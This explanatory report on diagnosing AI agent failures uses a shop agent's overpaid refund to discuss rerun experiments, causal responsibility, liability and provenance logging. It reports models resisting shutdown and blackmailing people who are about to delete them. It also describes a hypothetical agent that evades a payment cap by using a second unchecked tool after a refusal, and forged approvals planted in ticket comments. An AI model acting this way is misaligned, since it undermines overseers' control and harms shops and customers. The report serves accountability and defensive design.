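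The experiment is strong evidence against a survival drive in this setting, because the threat of replacement made no difference. Palisade's researchers accepted this, replying that they had never claimed a survival drive and that they also attributed most of the resistance to a push to complete the task. But they had tried the precedence instruction themselves, and it did not eliminate resistance in every model. One of them added that people can always find a prompt that removes a particular behavior and, if they search hard enough, one that produces almost any behavior. It therefore matters how hard the experimenters searched for the prompt that produced the resistance, and Palisade had found it on about the second attempt.

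A participant in a week-long project at BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, then repeated the comparison in Palisade's own environment. o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording (Palisade had reported 23.4%) and in none of 100 runs with instructions modeled on the DeepMind version. The clearer prompt evidently works for this model, though seeing no resistance in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

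It is less clear that the models misunderstood anything. The wording that still led to 15% resistance told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which already settles which instruction prevails. A model could have understood this and given it less weight than finishing the problems, and a more forceful instruction would still have changed its behavior. The rerun therefore shows that the model obeys a firm enough instruction, but not that it misunderstood the milder one.

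Gemini's reasoning provides some evidence that it misread the situation, more than the wording of the instruction. A model that takes the shutdown message for part of a puzzle has misjudged what the people running it want. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also noticed that Gemini sometimes made no tool call because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown. In their strict count, they classed this as non-compliance, although the model was trying to comply.

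An investigator of order 17 can better tell whether the agent misunderstood the approval or was unwilling to follow it by testing added information and added emphasis separately. One set of reruns could specify the item, with "refund the 40 item in order 17". Another could add only emphasis, with "refund order 17, and follow this approval exactly". If only specifying the item stops the overpayment, the agent probably misread the original message. If emphasis alone stops it, the agent had probably understood the limit, perhaps from the ticket, but didn't take it seriously enough.

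### Later experiments

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes similar, later work by Hopman and colleagues on tests in which models blackmail someone who is about to delete them. The prompt included a one-line instruction to consider what the model's situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Deleting that line reduced Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

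The line had a large effect, but deleting it did not clear up an ambiguity, because nobody could read an invitation to think about one's goals as permission to blackmail. A prompt can therefore cause a failure even if the model understood it. An investigator who finds an influential sentence still has to ask whether it supports the reading attributed to the agent.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also cites Macar and colleagues, who found that the sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. Without that experiment, a reader of the transcripts would naturally have taken those sentences as the motive.

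Anthropic has automated the procedure in a system called CHIVE. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model flags unexpected behavior. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behavior, editing the prompt and sampling again each time. This makes reruns practical for routine use, at least for failures in a test environment rather than in a live shop with customers and payments.

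### What reruns can't settle

A single clean rerun proves very little. If an agent fails 15% of the time, five reruns will all be clean by luck 44% of the time, and twenty will all be clean 4% of the time. The investigator also has to rerun the original wording. If "refund order 17" leads to a payment of 400 in 18 of 20 runs and the clearer message never does, the wording explains almost all of the failures. If the original leads to 400 in only one of 20 runs, a clean set with the clearer message is hardly any evidence that the wording mattered.

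Even a clear difference shows only the model's general tendency, not why the harmful run failed. Suppose the agent usually overpays because it misreads the message, and occasionally because an angry customer pressures it. The clearer wording would remove most failures, but the overpayment on order 17 could still have resulted from pressure. The chain of thought from the original run helps here, since a rerun produces new reasoning.

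The original model may also be unavailable, because providers update and retire models, and a successor may read the same message differently. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that after agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. A shop that relies on reruns should ask its provider how long the exact version will stay available.

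The shop also has to simulate the tools for a rerun, because it can't pay the customer again each time. Vispute and Kadam suggest replaying a case with the recorded tool results, which requires no live calls. But if the agent takes a different path in the rerun, there is no recorded result for the new call, and someone has to invent one. The model may also suspect that the simulation is a test and follow instructions more carefully than it did in the shop. In 96% of runs in one of the UK institute's pre-release evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

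Rewording a prompt may change more than its clarity. The DeepMind instruction gave shutdown precedence, but it also told the model to keep requesting problems, because some runs had ended with no call. This second addition might account for part of the improvement from 84% to 100%. "Refund the 40 item" also gives the model the number 40, which it might copy into the payment without understanding the approval any better. An instruction such as "refund only the damaged item in order 17" would test understanding more strictly, because the agent would have to find the item and its price.

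### What the supervisor meant

All of these tests compare the agent's behavior with an intended result, which for order 17 is the supervisor's 40. The investigator has to establish that result separately. No approval log shows what the approver understood. Zhao lists the approver's understanding among the things that cannot be established even with every record, including a grant from the authorization server. A grant for order 17 would prove that a signed-in person approved certain terms, but that person might have misread them or never read them.

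The supervisor can say what "refund order 17" meant, but by then the shop has lost money, which gives the supervisor a reason to say "I only meant the one item." Evidence from before the payment is better. If the ticket contains a complaint about one damaged item worth 40, and the supervisor opened that ticket just before writing the instruction, the claim is easy to believe. The claim would be weaker if the same supervisor had often written "refund order" followed by a number and accepted full refunds each time.

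The supervisor may also have had no definite meaning in mind. A supervisor who believed that order 17 contained a single item would have seen no difference between refunding the item and refunding the order. In that case, the failure came from the supervisor's mistaken belief about the order, not from the agent misunderstanding the instruction.

A shop can reduce the guesswork by having the agent state how it understood the instruction before it pays, for example "refund all five items on order 17, 400 in total?", and by storing the exact text shown on the supervisor's screen with the answer. If the supervisor replies "no, just the kettle", that would prevent the overpayment and record both how the agent understood the instruction and what the supervisor meant. A "yes" is harder to interpret, because the supervisor may have changed their mind about the other items or clicked without looking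 at the total.

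## How is a failure with several causes divided among them?

A bypass usually requires both an unguarded path and an agent that chooses to take it. On order 17 the agent decided to get around the cap, and the shop had left a payment tool without a check. If either had been different, the 400 would have stayed in the shop's account. The misread approval also had several causes: the supervisor wrote a vague message, the agent did not ask what it meant, and the refund tool accepted an approval that named no amount. An investigator can list these causes, but whoever has to pay for the loss will want to know how much each one mattered.

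The simplest test of a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the harm would have happened without it. The test fails when any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose the shop has two unchecked tools, one for bank transfers and one for card payouts, and the agent would have used whichever one worked. Adding a check to only one tool would not have prevented the payment, because the agent would have used the other. By the but-for test, neither missing check caused the payment, although the shop could have stopped it by checking both.

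### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causation, from *Causes and Explanations*, fixes the test by letting the investigator change other circumstances first. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would depend on the event under some such change, called a contingency. Further conditions exclude irrelevant details and contingencies that would produce the outcome by themselves.

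Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* assigns each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause would change the outcome. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before one voter's switch would change the result, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who supported the candidate has responsibility 1.

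Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, applied both ideas to databases. There, k is the smallest number of other facts one must delete before deleting the fact in question removes the answer. (For a missing answer, one adds facts instead.) In their example, a user asks for the genres of films directed by "Burton", expecting Tim Burton's gothic fantasies, and is surprised to see "Musical". The film *Sweeney Todd* has responsibility 1/3, because the answer depends on it only after one deletes the directors David and Humphrey Burton. The three Burtons also score 1/3 each, while some obscure films score 1/5. The ranking thus draws attention to the real fault, that the query searched by surname alone.

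For queries of this kind, a fact is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal witness, so why-provenance already contains the list of causes. Legal scholars have a similar test called NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares NESS with the structural account. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an audit system for groups of agents and proves that its causal test agrees with NESS in incidents where adding a condition can never prevent the harm.

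### Two ways to calculate the shares

Let m be the agent's choice to evade the cap, and let g1 and g2 be the missing checks on the two tools. The harm occurs if m is present with g1, g2 or both, written m·(g1 + g2) in the earlier notation. The minimal witnesses are {m, g1} and {m, g2}, so all three are actual causes.

Removing m alone prevents the payment, so k is 0 and m has responsibility 1. Adding a check to the first tool prevents the payment only if the second tool has one too, so k is 1 and g1 has responsibility 1/2. The same holds for g2. The three degrees of responsibility add up to 2.

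The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a single total instead. To calculate it, an investigator adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and for each order credits the whole harm to the cause that completes it.

| Order | Cause that completes the harm |
|---|---|
| m, g1, g2 | g1 |
| m, g2, g1 | g2 |
| g1, m, g2 | m |
| g1, g2, m | m |
| g2, m, g1 | m |
| g2, g1, m | m |

The agent's choice completes the harm in four of the six orders, and each missing check completes it in one, so the agent's choice has a share of 2/3 and each missing check 1/6.

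The results differ because responsibility is calculated separately for each cause and depends only on the nearest situation in which that cause is decisive. The Shapley value depends on how often a cause is decisive across all the orders in which the causes can be added, and the shares must add up to 1. A missing check is only one change away from being decisive, but in most orders it is not decisive, because either the agent's choice is not yet in place or the other unchecked tool has already completed the harm.

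Database researchers have criticized responsibility as a way to rank causes. *Quantifying Causal Effects on Query Answering in Databases* (2016) describes a network of six links in which three separate routes, of one, two and three links, connect two points. Every link has responsibility 1/3, even though the direct link connects the points by itself. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) also calls this counter-intuitive. The Shapley value is 7/12 for the direct link and 1/20 for each link of the longest route. According to *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (2025), the Shapley value is also the only measure with certain desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the total. It is therefore the more natural choice for dividing a failure among its causes. Responsibility suits the narrower question of how close a factor came to being decisive.

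Both measures behave oddly as a way of assigning fault if the shop leaves more tools unchecked.

| Unchecked tools | Responsibility of m | Responsibility of each missing check | Shapley share of m | Shapley share of all missing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/10 | 10/11 | 1/11 |

A shop that left ten tools open is assigned a much smaller share of the harm than a shop that left one open, even though it was more careless. The arithmetic is right, since any one check matters less when nine other tools are open.

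### Choosing what to count

One can avoid this result by treating "the shop runs payment tools without checks" as a single decision. The first row then applies regardless of the number of tools. Nothing in the log determines which description is correct. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are subjective to this extent, because they depend on how someone models the situation.

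A poor choice of which causes to vary can determine the verdict in advance. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) studied simulated payment cases in which some losses came from the agent's decisions and others from lost or delayed messages between financial systems. One method he tested could vary only the agent's actions. As he points out, it had no variable for messages, so it inevitably attributed to the agent every loss that faulty messages had caused, a total of $114,383.40. His agents were fixed procedures, not language models, which made every rerun exact but leaves open how well the other methods would work on a model whose behavior varies.

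In one of Sharma's cases, the agent lost $28.00 because one message never arrived and another came out of order. Fixing either message would have prevented the loss, so the Shapley value assigns $14.00 to each. The agent-only method assigns the full $28.00 to the agent for not shipping the goods at the start, when the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid.

Sharma also looked for the smallest set of repairs that would remove each loss. This took 2.3 reruns per case on average, compared with 280.1 for the Shapley value. In the shop, the equivalent is either to stop the agent from evading the cap or to put checks on both tools. A shop that only wants to know what to fix doesn't need shares, and a share of 1/6 could mislead it into thinking checks would accomplish little.

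A more detailed record can also change the numbers. The formula m·(g1 + g2) doesn't include which tool the agent used. If a better log shows that the money left through the transfer tool, adding that fact to the causal model reduces the responsibility of the card tool's missing check to 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Once the model includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is no longer a cause.

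The responsibility of the transfer tool's missing check rises to 1 if the investigator holds fixed that the agent never used the card tool. But that means imagining an agent that gives up when the transfer tool blocks the transfer, even though it could still use the card tool. If the investigator rules this out as unrealistic, the check's responsibility returns to 1/2.

### Foresight, duty and cost

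There would have been no payment if the customer of order 17 had not complained. If an investigator adds the complaint to the formula, its responsibility is 1 and its Shapley share is 5/12, the same as the agent's choice. The complaint gets these values even though the customer did nothing wrong, because causal measures count what made a difference. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the other actions a party could have taken.

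They do offer a separate measure that accounts for what a party knew. A party's degree of blame is its average responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting. For example, suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The one with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the shop manager who installed the transfer tool thought there was a 1% chance that the agent would try to evade the cap. The other tool had no check either, so the degree of blame for leaving this one unchecked is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. If the developer had warned the shop that the agent looks for another route in 20% of such cases, the manager should have used that figure, and the degree of blame would be 0.1. Chockler and Halpern note that lawyers argue in the same way about a doctor who should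 have known a drug's side effects. The record therefore needs to include the warnings the shop received and their dates.

Du and Chen report duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so an auditor can find that a party broke a rule but that the breach didn't change the outcome. If the shop had a third tool that could pay out no more than 50, leaving it unchecked might breach the shop's own security rules without contributing to the loss of 400.

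They also show why causing harm without breaching a duty should not count as fault. A malicious agent could follow the policy "if the message from agent X is present, give the harmful command and cite that message; otherwise behave". Agent X would then be a genuine but-for cause of the harm, even if it had followed its own rules. In Du and Chen's system, a party is culpable only if its own conduct breached a duty, so X could not be convicted in that case.

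None of these calculations include the effort needed to prevent the failure. The shop could probably have added both checks in an afternoon, while the developer might have spent months on retraining and only made evasion rarer. That is a good reason to assign the shop more responsibility than the 1/3 it gets from the Shapley value. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes scoring each party on several dimensions of responsibility and taking a weighted sum. This method can account for considerations like effort, but the result depends on whoever sets the weights.

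### Slips, mistakes and violations

Researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and industry face the same mixture of individual acts and weak defenses. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, separates active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with a system. Designers, managers and procedure writers create latent conditions, which may lie dormant for years. Reason compares a system's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in the slices briefly line up.

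Active failures include slips, mistakes and violations. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* defines a slip as an action that departs from what the person intended, and a mistake as one that departs from a suitable route to their goal. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without meaning harm.

| Category | Example on order 17 |
|---|---|
| Slip | typing 400 instead of 40 |
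| Mistake | taking "refund order 17" to mean every item |
| Violation | paying through the second tool after a refusal |
| Latent condition | the unchecked tool, or the lack of a clause on store credit |

The comparison is useful because it directs attention to the rules. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason reports that investigators in the nuclear industry could trace nearly 70% of human performance problems to bad or missing procedures. He also describes violations that a job makes necessary. British Rail forbade shunters to stand between wagons as the wagons came together, but some couplings were too short to attach at any other time. A shop creates a similar conflict if it tells its agent to settle every complaint in one conversation but has no supervisor on duty at night. The agent can't obey both instructions when a customer is owed 400.

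These categories are harder to apply to language models, however. Telling a slip from a violation requires knowing what the person intended, and people usually have an intention they can later describe. An investigator studying a model's failure has only the model's behavior and the text it generated. Ezell and colleagues use similar categories for agents, but define them as observable flaws in behavior that imply nothing about a human-like mind.

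Some failures fit none of the categories. In a poker experiment in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the price of staying in at 0.167. It correctly restated a rule under which it should have raised, then overrode the rule because of the hand's "marginal strength". The model gave a reason, so this wasn't a slip. It also knew the rule, had the right numbers, and had no evident motive to break the rule.

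Motives differ too. Reason attributes many violations to saved effort, excitement or a feeling of invulnerability, but an investigator can't simply assume that a model has any of these motives. His advice to make compliance the easier option may still apply. For example, an agent that can get an approval in seconds has less need for a second tool.

The distinction between active failures and latent conditions also applies differently to a model than to an employee. An employee's tendency to evade a cap belongs to one person, but a model's tendency is present in every shop that uses the model, because its developer's training produced it or failed to remove it. The choice on order 17 is an active failure, but the tendency behind it is a latent condition. Reason notes that latent conditions, unlike most active failures, can be found before an accident. That strengthens the case against a developer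 that never tested for evasion, and against a shop that ignored the results of such tests.

### Text planted by an outsider

In the earlier example, the agent's payment of 400 has three causes: a forged approval in a ticket comment, the agent's acceptance of it, and the lack of any check that it came from a supervisor. Removing any one of these would have prevented the payment, so each has responsibility 1 and a Shapley share of 1/3.

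The equal shares don't show that only the customer set out to cause the loss. As with EchoLeak, the agent may have been deceived (a misunderstanding) or complied knowingly (a bypass). To tell which happened, the investigator has to track which words in the model's input came from the customer.

The customer's dishonesty doesn't automatically excuse the others. Planted instructions are a well-known danger, so a shop that lets anyone write in its tickets can foresee that someone will falsely claim an approval. Ezell and colleagues classify the malicious text as a contextual factor and poor filtering as a system factor, and recommend corrective action on both. An agent in the middle may only have passed the comment on. Du and Chen call a party that relays content faithfully a "conduit", which distinguishes it from the party that introduced the false claim.

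### Who benefits from which diagnosis

The model's developer would prefer a finding that the shop left out a rule, failed to check a tool or wrote a vague approval, while the shop would prefer that the model be found to have misbehaved. Reason observed the same incentive in human organizations, where managers benefit from separating a worker's unsafe act from any institutional responsibility.

The Shapley shares depend on which variables are listed as causes, so the two companies can disagree about the list. The developer can describe the missing checks as one decision, which makes the shop's share 1/2. The shop can list its two tools separately, which lowers its share to 1/3. If it also lists the developer's training alongside the agent's choice, its share falls to 1/6. Each description is defensible, so the companies should agree on the variables before anything goes wrong.

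They also hold different evidence. The developer has the training records and may have the full reasoning text, while the shop has the policy, the approvals and the tool logs. Ezell and colleagues warn that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find, and a shop has little reason to volunteer that it ignored a warning. Both have an interest in blaming someone else when they can, such as the supervisor who wrote the approval.

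### From cause to liability

A court would need more than a causal finding. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that a negligence claim in American law generally requires a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. An AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault or pay. The 2/3 that the Shapley value assigns to the agent's choice must therefore go to a person or a company, and the calculation does not determine which. The shop bears 1/3 of the loss if that share goes to the developer, but all of it if the law treats the agent's acts as the shop's own.

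Even after a jury has assigned each party a percentage of fault, how much each defendant owes depends on the legal rule. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an injury worth $100,000 in which the victim is 1% at fault, defendant A 1% and defendant B 98%. Under proportionate liability, A owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from A alone, which matters if B has no money. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing.

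They also asked 199 participants to act as jurors in two incidents each and divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the system itself. About 36% assigned some to the system. After learning that it could not bear fault, they divided the fault again. Some of the system's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the system, depending on how one calculates the shift. The participants judged short written scenarios without lawyers or deliberation, so real juries may differ. But the result suggests that a report that gives only "the model misbehaved" as the cause could leave the supervisor or the customer bearing part of the model's share of the fault.

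Legislators and companies can set the division themselves. A 2026 Colorado law divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions. Elsewhere, Nguyen and colleagues expect the two companies to set the division largely by contract. A contract between the shop and its developer could make the shop liable for every payment made through an unchecked tool, even when the agent knowingly exceeded the cap.

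## How is provenance captured from running programs and agents?

The shop and its developer can argue about their shares of responsibility only if somebody recorded the relevant links while the agent was running. Recording them is fairly easy for the refund tool, which applies written rules and can store the ones it used. It is harder for the model, whose workings are opaque even to its developer, and for the many other programs that the harness starts. Operating-system researchers have worked on a version of this problem since the early 2000s by recording each program's inputs and outputs and inferring the links from them.

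### Recording reads and writes

King and Chen (2003), in *Backtracking Intrusions*, wanted to find out how an attacker had entered a computer. Their system, BackTracker, logs events through which one process or file can affect another, such as a process starting another process, reading a file or writing one. An administrator gives it a sign of the break-in, such as a suspicious file, and it works backwards:

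1. It finds the process that wrote the file.
2. It finds what started that process and which files the process had read before the write.
3. It repeats this for each new process and file until it reaches something that came from outside, such as a network connection to a web server.

The logging slowed a demanding workload by 9% and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day.

*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes a storage system that automatically collects each file's ancestry, so nobody has to keep a separate record by hand. CamFlow, from *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2017), records activity across a whole Linux machine, including network traffic. It does this at the points where the kernel, the core of the operating system, already makes security decisions. Because earlier systems had produced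 too much data, CamFlow lets an operator capture only what an application needs.

None of these systems relies on the observed program to report its own activity, which is useful for coding agents. If an agent runs a cleanup script, the harness may log only the command, while a kernel record can list every file the script deleted. Kernel records would be less useful to the shop, because the payment takes place on the provider's machines and the shop's own kernel would record only an encrypted connection.

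The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains technical standards for the web, published a common vocabulary for provenance in 2013. Its data model, PROV-DM, has three main types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a message. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, and can be a person, a company or any kind of program. For order 17, a record might contain these statements:

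```
used(call-31, ticket-17)
used(call-31, supervisor-message)
wasGeneratedBy(payment-17, call-31)
wasAssociatedWith(call-31, support-agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(support-agent, shop)
```

They don't imply that the payment depended on the supervisor's message. PROV records that dependence with a separate relation, `wasDerivedFrom(payment-17, supervisor-message)`, which someone has to assert. A recorder that captures only inputs and outputs doesn't have enough information to justify that assertion.

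### Dependency explosion

Suppose the shop's harness runs all day as a single process, reading 200 tickets and making a payment after each one. A process-level recorder doesn't capture which ticket led to which payment, so it has to link each payment to every ticket the process has read so far. The first payment gets one link and the last gets 200, for a total of 20,100 possible links, of which only 200 are real.

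Researchers call this dependency explosion. It affects any long-running program, such as a browser or mail server. Tracing back several steps makes it worse, because each wrongly suspected input has its own long list of suspected inputs.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) proposes splitting a program's execution into smaller units. Many long-running programs handle requests in a loop, usually one request per pass. The paper's system, BEEP, finds these loops in the program's machine code and treats each pass as a unit. BEEP then links each output only to the inputs of its own unit and of any other unit that passed data to that unit through memory. If each pass in the shop's harness handles one ticket, the 20,100 links shrink to 200.

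The result depends on where the units begin and end. If they are too large, false links remain. If the recorder misses data that one unit passes to another through memory, a real link is lost, which is worse for an investigator because nothing in the record shows that it is missing.

### The context window recreates the problem

The developer of a harness can mark the units directly, without searching machine code for loops, by giving each conversation, turn or tool call its own identifier. But a single call to the model can't be split further, because everything in the context window enters the same calculation and any token (a word fragment that the model processes) may have influenced the action.

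Suppose the input behind the payment on order 17 consists of 60 items: 40 policy clauses, 12 ticket comments, the supervisor's message and seven tool results. A PROV record would correctly list all 60 as used by the call. The graph would be the same whether the agent relied on the supervisor's message or on a customer's comment. Database lineage similarly puts all the contributing inputs into one set, but here some of the 60 items may have contributed nothing.

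Starting a new session for every order shortens the list of candidates, because a comment on order 16 can't influence order 17 unless the agent's memory persists between sessions. Nian and colleagues warn that an agent that serves several users through shared storage can reapply one user's material to another, even with no attacker involved. A record therefore has to show when each memory was written, in which session and from what source.

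Even a correct list of influences would not show whether the agent had good grounds for an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates what influenced an action from what justified it. It defines *execution provenance* as a graph of a whole run, including what caused what. *Evidence tracing* is a narrower view that keeps only relations such as support, contradiction and the copying of content. A tool's output or a false memory can cause an agent to act without justifying the action.

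The forged approval described earlier is such a case, because it prompted the payment but gave no valid support for it. Conversely, the shop's cap is a good reason to refuse 400 in cash, even if it had no influence on what the agent did. Someone investigating a bypassed rule needs both views, one to show that the rule forbade the payment and the other to show what the agent did with the rule.

Wang and colleagues add a *candidate* link when content could have flowed from a source to a claim but nobody recorded that the source supported the claim. The link marks only a possible contribution, since they don't infer support from a text's presence alone. For order 17, most of the 60 links would be candidates at best.

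### Ways to narrow down the influences

A full snapshot of the context avoids the question by keeping everything. It includes every influence that reached the model through its input and makes reruns possible, but it leaves the investigator with all 60 candidates. It can also take a lot of space. If each of 100 calls adds 10 kilobytes to the context, saving the whole context every time takes about 50 megabytes, while storing each message only once, as suggested earlier, takes about one.

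Declared dependencies are much shorter. The agent, or software around it, names the inputs behind an action. An agent can omit an input that mattered or cite one that didn't, as with the self-reported reasons discussed earlier. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a different kind of declaration. In its sample records, each action carries a `parent_id` that points to the user's prompt or approval that led to it. Software passes this identifier along with the request, so the link doesn't depend on the agent's account of its reasons. But each sample record has room for only one parent. If the payment on order 17 followed both a customer's complaint and a supervisor's message, the `parent_id` could point to only one of them. The investigator would learn which conversation the payment belonged to, but not which sentence mattered.

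Labels that follow data come from computer security, where researchers mark untrusted input and track where it goes. A simple version fails with agents because a model's output might depend on anything in its input. If any of the input came from a customer, the output has to carry that customer's label, and soon everything is labeled.

CaMeL, from Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by dividing the work:

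1. One model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
3. If the program has to extract something from untrusted text, a second model does so. It has no access to tools, and its answer carries the label of the text.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

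If the shop worked this way, an approval extracted from a ticket comment would carry the customer's label, and the refund tool could reject it. The labels are also reliable evidence because ordinary code assigns them. Database provenance depends on having a written program that someone can inspect, and CaMeL restores that condition.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks that include planted instructions, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, while an undefended system solved 84%. The drop may be larger for a support agent, because its next step often depends on what the ticket says. Labels also wouldn't catch the misread approval, because "refund order 17" did come from a supervisor.

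A label can also be part of the text itself. Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly shifts a model's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who holds the key can estimate which of several agents wrote each passage, even if no log survives. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test, after the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it was right 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method can help identify which agent wrote a text, but not what information that agent relied on.

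PROV-AGENT (Souza and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C vocabulary with prompts, model responses and tool calls, and connects them to the rest of a workflow. It was designed for scientific computing, where one agent's output often becomes another's input. Someone who finds a wrong result can trace it to the response that introduced the error and retrieve the prompt behind it. Within that model call, though, the graph records only that the model used the prompt as a whole.

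| Method | What it could record about the payment on order 17 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | all 60 items in the input | includes items that had no influence |
| Dependency declared by the agent | "the supervisor's approval" | may omit an influence or invent one |
| Parent identifier | the message or complaint that started the run | one pointer for several possible causes |
| Labels on data | the approval came from a supervisor's account | does not show how the agent read it |
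| PROV-AGENT | prompt, response, tool call and payment in one graph | does not separate influences within a prompt |

These methods complement each other, and a team could reasonably store snapshots, label the source of every item in them and use the agent's own account only as a starting point for checks. There is little evidence on which combination works best. Wang and colleagues' survey covers 26 benchmarks and datasets, and none of them tests the complete chain from source to outcome. Many papers on enforcing rules during a run and on monitoring agents have also not been peer reviewed, and Wang and colleagues advise giving less weight to conclusions in those areas.

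### Where the recorder sits

A good data model doesn't help if the recorder misses the event. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) says that developers of agent software scatter permission checks across individual tools and log inconsistently. Yu proposes wrapping each function in a standard layer that writes a log entry before the call and another if the call fails.

Under the proposal, the audit trail should include each call's parameters and the agent's reasoning, but the sample code stores only the function's name, the time, the session and the phase, plus the error message after a failure. For order 17, that would add little to what is already in the payment log.

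The order of the layers also affects what gets recorded. Yu's example lists the permission check first and the audit trail last. If the check stops a forbidden call before the audit layer runs, the refused attempt goes unrecorded unless the check writes its own entry. Without that entry, the second-tool history would look like an ordinary payment. A shop should put the audit layer outside the check, so that the audit layer receives every request along with the decision.

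*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) also requires each entry to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action, because an entry written after a payment can't prove that any check took place beforehand. A record of a decision to deny or escalate must come before the action. In systems that European law classes as high-risk, every payment needs an entry for the authorization and a later one for the outcome.

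This is a sensible rule, but the earlier entry can mislead. Its outcome is "success" if the action was allowed to proceed. A component that records calls to the shop's unchecked tool might well write "success" because no check blocked the call, and the entry would look the same as one for a payment that had passed a check. An optional field can name the rule that governed the decision. Without it, the entry doesn't show whether any rule applied, which is also the problem with a policy engine that returns "Permit" in both cases.

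### What the current formats keep

Several groups are trying to standardize agent logs, but none of the formats below is a finished standard. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats many companies use to monitor software. According to its *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project now keeps its conventions for generative AI in a separate repository. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, describes that repository as still in development and warns against assuming field names are final.

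The other three are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit one, and it expires after six months unless renewed. Sharif's draft, now in its second version (August 2026), is so far one author's proposal. Kühlewind and Birkholz published the second version of theirs in September. The IETF had declined a request for a session on the subject two months earlier, according to the history of Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Only *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is backed by an IETF working group, which adopted the draft and replaced it with a version that Zhao calls AIMS.

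The table compares the four with the fields that the three diagnoses need.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz | AIMS minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction as delivered to the model | optional | optional, as a hash | the user's prompt, but not necessarily the assembled input | no |
| Policy version | no dedicated field | optional policy identifier | not in the sample records | no |
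| Rules consulted | no dedicated field | optional, the governing rule | not in the sample records | no |
| Refusals | as errors | yes, with optional reasons | yes | yes, as a decision |
| Full arguments | optional | hash only | not in the sample records | no |
| Approvals | no dedicated field | escalations, and optionally human overrides | yes | only as an authorization decision |

OpenTelemetry comes closest to storing what the model received. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the system instructions and for the messages in the order the model got them, and its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* shows a tool call's arguments within that message history. But a developer has to switch these fields on, and the software may shorten or filter them. By default, a shop would have the model's name and the number of tokens, which help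 with performance and billing but not with a disputed refund. TinyFish's commentary on the conventions similarly criticizes them for identifying which software ran but not who authorized it or under what constraints.

The AIMS draft is nearly the reverse. Kasselman and colleagues require seven groups of facts in every deployment's audit events:

- the agent's identity
- the user or system it acts for
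- the tool or resource
- the requested action and the decision on it
- the time and an identifier that links related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause.

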